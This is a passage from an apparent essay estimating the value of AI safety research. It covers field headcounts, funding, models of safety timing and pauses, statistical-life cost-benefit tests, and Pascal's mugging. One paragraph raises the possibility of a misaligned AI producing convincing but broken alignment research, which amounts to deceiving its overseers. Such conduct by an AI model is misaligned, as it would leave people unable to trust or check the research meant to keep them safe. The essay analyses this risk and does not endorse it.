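A problem may also be impossible, or nobody may know how to attack it. Physicists do not work on teleportation, because the laws of nature may forbid it and nobody would know where to begin. Another commenter cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, whose staff said they saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem. If they are right, doubling the number of researchers would mostly add people who also have no plan for solving it. A field can be neglected for this reason, so a small number of researchers is sometimes evidence that progress is hard to make.

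The problem might also be so easy that companies solve it while making useful products. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, a 30% chance that no feasible amount of work is enough, and a 40% chance that the difficulty lies between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years. The value of a person-year then falls from 1.1 millionths to 0.43 millionths, and 20 person-years are worth 1 part in 115,000. A 60% chance that the work is useless therefore reduces its expected value by only about 60%.

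It is easy to apply the discount twice, though. Christiano's 10% already accounts for the easy worlds, because he allowed for a good chance that trial and error would be enough. Someone who starts from his figure should discount only for the impossible worlds, which leaves about 0.6 millionths.

### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical areas. The count includes 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

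These are guesses based on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and they are probably too low. Commenters were surprised by the small numbers at the big companies. Because the new count had raised the figures for earlier years, one commenter inferred that the true current total might also be 50% to 100% higher than the count, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 people in 2025. The number has surely risen since. A spring 2026 overview of hiring forecast that training programmes in technical research alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, though not all of them will find jobs in the field.

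The number of AI safety papers has grown faster than the number of people working on safety. A project that used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences found 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth is coming from researchers whom a count of safety organisations would miss. However, some safety papers, such as those on how to stop users from tricking a chatbot, may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

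Funding has grown fastest of all in the past year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical safety, security, and recruiting and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The table of thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Several of the 2026 entries are targets or estimates.

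Under logarithmic returns, tripling the money cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third. But money and people complement each other, so a fast rise in one makes the other scarcer by comparison. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and experienced researchers who can supervise beginners are especially hard to find. The recruiting advertisement *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That sum doesn't measure how much good the grantmaker would do, since a colleague might have made many of the same grants a few months later. Still, it suggests that a person with a scarce skill can have a far larger marginal effect than the field's average.

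For everyone else, the effect of the field's growth depends on when the danger arrives. Cotton-Barratt notes that research nobody does now will usually get done later, so doing it today is valuable to the extent that it puts the field further ahead at each later date. If there is a deadline, the formula should use the total work done by then. The rise from 400 people to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. If that continues, and each year's work is equally useful, the field will have done roughly 4,400 person-years of work between 2022 and the end of 2026, and about 20,000 by the end of 2030. With difficulty between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years and 10% at stake, one extra person-year in 2026 lowers the risk by 2.5 millionths if the decisive moment comes at the end of 2026, but by only 0.5 millionths if it comes at the end of 2030.

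A short timeline raises the value of each person-year of work, because fewer other people will have had time to contribute. But it also leaves a newcomer fewer years to work, so someone who expects the outcome to be settled in three years can count only three years of their own effort, even if they plan to work for twenty.

### When to do the work

How useful a person-year is depends on when the work is done. Later researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which was Hanson's reason for waiting, but earlier work protects people for longer and gives others something to build on. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

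Gan put these considerations into a mathematical model in November 2026. In it, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety, and the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The chance of permanently losing control along the way is 75%. That figure is a judgement and, like the others in the scenario, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI development.

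In the model, some of the danger builds up each month that a powerful system is running, and the rest comes with each step to a more powerful one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged. Extra time helps only if people use it to learn how to make the systems safer.

Gan then asks whether a government could promise both to keep the risk below about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. Without any protection, the most capable system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. The whole task would take about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the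 government couldn't keep both promises under any policy.

One policy that does well in the model is for a company to put everything into safety first and then develop AI along its original path. Computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can match its original progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers receive 13% less service over five years than they otherwise would have.

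Halving the risk every 2.9 months is a very optimistic assumption compared with the commenter's figure of a 5% to 10% reduction for every doubling of work. At 10% per doubling, halving the risk once takes between six and seven doublings, or roughly a hundred times as much work. The model shows how much could depend on how productive safety research is, but it gives no evidence that the research is highly productive.

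The advice about timing is less sensitive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that when companies take extra computing power for safety from customers, they should use more of it early. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger still to come, and computing power becomes more valuable to customers as models improve. Taking 11.5% of customers' service during the 18 months and using it this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower. Committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how productive the research will be has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

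### How much time a delay buys

Slowing AI development is another way to get more safety work done before the danger arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it.

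The pause delays the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate of a median delay of two to three days and adds that the model probably understates the delay slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

With 1,100 people in the field, two to three extra days add only six to nine person-years of work. Even if each person-year is worth 1.1 millionths of the future, the total is no more than 1 part in 100,000. But this estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. According to a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would itself count as extra effort.

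Waiting periods would do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment, which would mean a delay of about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

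Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results, as expected, since they use the AI Futures Project's model. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model already released, which is only slightly behind the new one.

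In a field of 1,100 people, 126 extra days amount to about 380 person-years of research. At the same rate, that is worth roughly 1 part in 2,400 of the future. Someone whose policy work made such a rule five percentage points more likely would add an expected 19 person-years of other people's research, about as much as a whole career. The comparison favours policy work, at least for people with a realistic chance of influencing a law. It overstates the value of policy work if the extra months also mean more exposure to systems that are already dangerous, as they do in Gan's model.

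The AI Futures Project wants far longer delays. In July it proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risk very small.

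### When AI systems can do the research

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Systems that can do research on AI capabilities can presumably do much safety research too. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against badly built AI. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating safety research "nebulous" and doubts that, even with AI's help, the field is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

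If AI systems succeed in automating alignment research, an ordinary person-year of human work will be worth almost nothing. Suppose that alignment could need anything from 100 to a billion person-years of work, and that AI systems do the equivalent of a million before the decisive moment. One more human person-year is then worth 6 billionths of the future, and 20 are worth about 1 part in 8 million. If the total work done by then were only 10,000 person-years, each extra person-year would be worth a hundred times more.

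The automation might also come too late. If there is a 10% chance that useful AI researchers do not arrive before the danger does, and the total stays at 10,000, that chance contributes 0.06 millionths per person-year, more than nine-tenths of the value of human work. Human research that AI could soon do equally well is therefore valuable mainly because AI might not do it in time.

Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in total effort adds the same chance of success whether the total is ten thousand person-years or ten million, so work that improves the automated research by a given percentage doesn't lose value as the total grows. A person who made AI safety researchers 1% more productive would save about 1 part in 16,000 of the future, provided that the difficulty still lies in the range. That would be a lot for one person to achieve, but even a 0.1% improvement would save 1 part in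 160,000, fifty times as much as adding 20 years of ordinary research to the million person-years.

The value of that productivity may depend most on whether people can trust the results. A misaligned system could produce alignment research that looks convincing but does not work, and Christiano's pessimism in 2019 came partly from the lack of any reliable way to tell good intentions from patient deception. If people cannot check the research, even a million person-years of it might be worthless, so human work on how to check it has to come first.

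Someone also has to decide how much of the new AI labour goes to safety, because companies will be able to use the same AI researchers to make their models more capable, which shortens the time available. On the same assumptions, doubling safety's share of AI labour, for example from 5% to 10%, would save about 1 part in 230 of the future's value. A person who raised the probability of that change by one in a thousand would therefore save about 1 part in 230,000 in expectation.

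Human effort therefore loses value where it only adds to research that AI will soon do in far larger amounts. It can keep or gain value where it determines how much of the AI's effort goes to safety and whether the results are sound. Both kinds of work are worth most before AI research is automated. An experienced engineer or civil servant can start next month, but a student who needs five more years of training is relying on that automation taking at least as long.

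## The case when only people alive today are counted

Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can still use the general formula, but with a far smaller V. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so saving 1 part in 20,000, as Christiano estimated, would mean 410,000 lives. L becomes the expected share of living people whom an AI catastrophe would kill, and a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless counts for much less than it does to a longtermist. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people then alive, so a 22% chance of a takeover would give an L of 11%.

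The date of the catastrophe also matters more. A catastrophe in 2030 would kill almost exactly the people alive now, but by 2090 most of today's adults will have died of other causes, so preventing a catastrophe then would do little for them.

### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on making people slightly safer. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate it by asking people directly, or by observing what they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies use figures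 of about $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this order, not that the response to Covid was the right size.

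### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of some years. The best division satisfies this rule:

**s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life**

Here, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

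The rule comes from comparing the cost and benefit of a small increase in safety spending. A 1% increase costs people 1% of what they already spend on safety. It lowers the risk by 1% of its current level times the elasticity, and the benefit is that reduction times the value of life. People should raise spending until the cost equals the benefit, and dividing both by consumption gives the formula.

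Jones first tries inputs he considers low: an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180. Their product is 0.018, so safety spending should be about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year in the United States.

The full model lets the elasticity change as spending rises. Its baseline has a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

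| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care modestly about future generations | 29.5% |

"Modestly" here means caring about only as many future people as are alive today. Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so including these people triples what is at stake.

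Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. With the same modest concern for future people, the average rose to 18.4%, and spending nothing was best in only 15% of the runs.

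Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it returns. In the model this happens, approximately, when

**effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1**

Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the effectiveness or the removable share were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing would also be best if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

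### A problem with the percentages

These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation. At baseline, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay several times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look ten times smaller than it is. Measuring both in ten-year periods changes the baseline answer to zero. The 15.8% figure is then correct for an initial risk of 10%, not 1%. In the simulations, where the period varies from 5 to 20 years, risks would have to be 5 to 20 times higher to justify the same spending. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes a total for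 the whole period, or 0.18% a year for a decade.

This correction applies to the March 2025 version. The abstract of the final chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. It omits the 15.8% and 8.1% figures.

The corrected model is much more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. Under this model, a country should spend a large part of its income on safety if the risk of extinction is 10%, but nothing if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38% and the other baseline inputs are unchanged.

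But the argument that present spending is too low doesn't depend on the large percentages. Even 0.18% of US GDP is about $50 billion a year, while the funders in Manifund's table expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The 0.18% figure assumes an elasticity of 0.01, which is low compared with the earlier estimate of 0.07 to 0.15. If the elasticity were still 0.1 at a much higher level of spending, the corrected rule would again give 1.8% of GDP a year.

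The zero results also depend on the assumption that there are no especially good projects to fund first. In the model, the first $10 billion eliminates only about 1 part in 4,000 of the removable risk, because each billion eliminates the same fraction of what is left. With logarithmic returns, early spending achieves far more than later spending, so a government could have good reason to fund the best few projects even if a programme costing a tenth of GDP would be a waste.

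### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley start by proposing a package of specific projects for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

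The calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
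4. If the country pays the whole cost now and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces that to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. If only they are counted, the package's benefit is $517 billion, still well above its cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main estimate of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

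The estimate of risk reduction is the weakest input. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This figure is a judgement, but the package would still break even at one in 1,600 when all Americans are counted.

Shulman and Thornley allot very little of the money to AI work, at most $10 billion over the decade, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. At their valuation, the AI work would pay for itself even at $10 billion if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. They use Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove only about 0.15% of the risk. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the work would have to remove about 15% of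 it.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't rely on the longtermist case, because it would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and a democratic government could not keep such a policy for long.

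They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much for the long-term future, since it would already justify funding the best projects and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

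The exceptions are projects that do little for people alive today, such as a refuge for a few survivors. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually.

### Why a government and a donor can disagree

A project that passes this test for a government may still be one that a charitable donor should turn down. Lowering the risk that everyone dies by one percentage point prevents 82 million expected deaths. Leading global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor could prevent the same number of deaths for $410 billion, if the charities could absorb that much money at the same cost per life. A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should therefore pay no more than $410 billion for the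 one-point reduction.

At $100,000 each, 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion for their own protection. That is more than 80 times the donor's limit, although Americans are only about 4% of the people the reduction would protect. The sum is larger than a year's US GDP, so it isn't a realistic budget. The rate people will pay to reduce small risks does not hold for payments that would take most of their income.

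The two limits differ because they compare safety with different uses of money. The value of a statistical life compares it with other things that fairly rich people could buy for themselves. The $5,000 figure compares it with saving some of the poorest people in the world, who die of diseases that are cheap to prevent. If a one-point reduction cost $1 trillion, the US government should pay for it, but the donor would also be right to fund health programmes instead, because the same money would save more than twice as many lives there.

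Without government help, self-interest doesn't lead individuals to work on reducing the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, a researcher who lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million provides a benefit worth $3.4 billion to Americans, but the researcher's own share is worth $10. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about people who campaign for safety, who bear most of the burden and receive very little of the benefit.

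### Do donors need to care about future people?

Some supporters of work on AI risk think the danger to living people is reason enough to make that work a top priority, and that talk of trillions of future lives only puts people off. Others think it would be misleading to recruit people with this argument, because if future generations aren't counted, the comparison with global health is close enough to go either way.

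The table below uses the earlier estimates of what a person-year achieves to show how close the comparison with health charity might be. It assumes that a person-year costs $200,000, which would save 40 lives if given to a leading health charity. Except in the last row, it also assumes that alignment needs between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years of work. L is the expected share of living people who would die.

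| L | Total work done before the danger arrives | Living people saved per extra person-year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 person-years | 8,900 | $22 |
| 1% | 10,000 person-years | 890 | $225 |
| 0.2% | 100,000 person-years | 18 | $11,000 |
| 10% | 1 million, mostly by AI systems (difficulty up to a billion) | 50 | $4,000 |

In the first two rows, AI research comes out far ahead of global health even when only people alive today are counted. In the third, global health is ahead by a factor of two, and in the last the two are about equal. A donor who cares only about living people therefore needs to estimate how much other work will happen. A longtermist who values the future even ten times as much as the present would favour AI work in every row.

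The comparison is less favourable to work on AI risk than it appears in the table, for two reasons. Health charities mostly save young children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of a global catastrophe would. There is also good evidence from trials that bed nets and vitamin supplements work, while the figures for AI research come from assumed curves.

Contractualism favours global health regardless of these totals. Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and they usually refuse to add up small benefits to many people. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses this view to defend donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Any particular future person has almost no chance of existing, so their claim to help is extremely weak, while a donor can be highly confident of doing a great deal for someone in poverty.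 The same reasoning counts against AI work done for people alive today, because a person whose chance of survival rises by one in a million has a much weaker claim than a child who would otherwise die of malaria.

Most people are not contractualists and care at least somewhat about people born after today. Anyone who would mourn the end of humanity, as well as the people who died, has a reason to give work on AI risk some extra weight. In the last row of the table, very little extra weight would be enough.

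### What living people lose if AI arrives later

Advanced AI might also save lives, and people who die before it arrives will miss that benefit. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a delay of a few years matters little to a longtermist. But such a delay can matter as much as the catastrophe to someone who counts only people alive today.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no income can exceed. The highest acceptable risks are:

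| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little to gain from becoming much richer and could lose everything. Longer lives would justify a larger risk. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the extra century does not lose its value the way extra income does.

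Jones leaves out the options of spending money to make AI safer and waiting until it is, both of which would matter in practice. A society that would accept a 29% risk if it had no alternative should still prefer to wait a few years and face a 5% risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes the option of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20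 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. When waiting is possible, the best date depends on how fast safety work lowers the danger. These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that give living people the most expected years:

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
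| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 50% fall in a year takes a 20% risk to 10%. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying of something else that year. Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He suggests that a pause of months or a few years at that point would often be best.

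The model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year), because most living people are not yet old. For a 10% risk that halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 19 months with the 2.5% death rate and about 40 months with the actual one.

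People would also disagree about the best date, because the old and the seriously ill have more to lose from waiting than the young do. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want more caution for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want less for their parents' sake. His calculation leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which many people hold as strongly as any wish about their own lives. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not imply any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent.

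Deaths during a delay can still determine whether a policy is worthwhile. The 60-day waiting period that Gould and Bostock studied would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, during which about 21 million people will die. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay loses 21 million lives, while the extra safety research saves an expected 3.4 million by lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 2,400. Someone who counts only living people has to weigh those deaths, though a longtermist can ignore them. The 21 million is an upper limit, since new treatments need testing and take years to reach most patients, and many people would die in those months whatever AI could do. The 3.4 million may be far too low if companies use the time well. In Gan's model, a year devoted to safety cuts the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%, which would easily justify the wait.

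Most safety research avoids this conflict because it lowers the risk without changing the launch date. If survivors can expect to live 1,400 years, cutting the risk at launch by one percentage point adds 14 years to each living person's life expectancy, compared with less than five months if survivors have 40 years left. This doesn't favour AI work over malaria prevention, since a child saved from malaria would have the same chance of a very long life. Safety research can also bring the benefits forward. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 90% a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 1.7. Research delays the benefits only if it takes people or computing power away from building more capable systems. In that case, it helps living people only if the reduction in risk outweighs the harm from the delay.

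## Acting on a small chance of making a difference

The comparisons so far treat a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 20 million lives as being as good as saving 1,000 lives for certain. Some people reject this reasoning when the chance is very small. They say that someone who spends a career on AI risk will almost certainly change nothing, and has accepted a bad bet only because the stakes are so large. They call this a Pascal's mugging.

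### The mugger's offer

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger can and will do this. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18, or 100 happy days, in exchange for a wallet worth one. Pascal hands it over because he always maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on the value of happy days.

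The mugger can promise any number of days, so a low probability doesn't protect Pascal unless it falls as fast as the promise grows. It does fall earlier in the dialogue, when Pascal turns down an offer of 2,000 times the money in his wallet because he doubts that the mugger has that much. But once the mugger claims to have magical powers, a huge reward is hardly less believable than a modest one.

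The name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that machines might take such offers seriously. He wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that people laugh the mugger off, but an AI that calculated every probability might base all its actions on tiny differences between absurd stories.

### Which probability matters

A forum post from April 2026 argues that both usual positions on AI safety are mistaken. One is that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, and the other is that it can't be, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is high.

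The post tests this reply with an example. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is one in a "bajillion", but the flip will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

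A 50% chance of a bad outcome isn't enough to justify paying to prevent it, because the decision depends on the chance that paying changes the outcome. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) also separate the probability of extinction from the probability that one donor prevents it in *On the desire to make a difference*. A high p(doom) is necessary for a good chance of averting a catastrophe, since nobody can avert one that wasn't going to happen, but it isn't sufficient.

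The post also rejects the other position, on the grounds that the chance of personally averting an AI catastrophe isn't minute. Its reasons are that the outcome is still open and that its readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The second reason is weak. If each person in a chain of four has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message reaches the president one time in 10,000. With a 1% chance at each step, that falls to one time in 100 million, and the president may still ignore it. One commenter with experience of politics says that legislators and their staff are much easier to reach than people think, which would shorten the chain.

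Other commenters raised objections:

- People who mention a high p(doom) are often discussing what governments should do. A government could probably reduce the risk a great deal, so a high risk does give it a high chance of making a difference. The post's author accepted this, but thought the same assumption far too doubtful for individuals.
- Many people who don't donate to AI safety already say that their reason is the low chance of influencing the outcome, so the post may be correcting a mistake that they don't make.
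- A small chance of preventing a catastrophe may come with a small chance of causing one. The author agreed that both belong in the calculation, and the next section covers the second.
- Nobody had said how large the chance must be to justify a whole career, as opposed to a cheap precaution such as wearing a seatbelt.

### Small chances that people already act on

Another forum post proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold. People routinely take precautions against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and others consider them prudent. Most of the estimates below come from that post:

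| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An engine fails during a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| One person's work averts an AI catastrophe, on Christiano's 2019 figure | 1 in 20,000 |
| Someone who crosses a road once without looking is seriously injured | 1 in 125,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight | Below 1 in 1 million |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
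| A "planet killer" asteroid hits the Earth in a given century | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| The mugger keeps his promise to Pascal | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Christiano's figure is 500 billion times the mugger's. The estimate for 20 years of human research in a world where AI systems do most of the work is much lower, at 1 in 8 million, but even that is similar to the chance of casting a decisive vote in a large election.

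Voting can be worthwhile even when one vote is very unlikely to change the result, because the result affects so many people. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would make each of 10 million citizens $1,000 better off. The vote is then worth $1,000 to the citizens in expectation. If the country were ten times larger, the chance would be ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times greater, so the vote would still be worth $1,000.

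One commenter argued that voting is a poor comparison because democracy works only if most people vote, so a vote helps to maintain the system even when it doesn't change the result. They also thought cancer research was a poor comparison, because it produces several useful breakthroughs every year, whereas people working on AI safety may never learn whether they succeeded. AI safety work is closer to that of a building inspector or a pilot practising for engine failure, who will probably never prevent a disaster and may not know it if they do.

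Inspectors are paid, though, and a seatbelt takes two seconds to fasten, so neither example involves much sacrifice. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices at odds of one in a million. Someone who could save 1,000 lives through health programmes would make a real sacrifice by working on AI risk instead, because on Christiano's figure there is a 99.995% chance that they avert nothing and the 1,000 people die. The seatbelt comparison shows that the chance of success is large enough to count. Whether it justifies the sacrifice depends on the value of success, as in any other expected-value calculation.

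### A share of value and a chance of success

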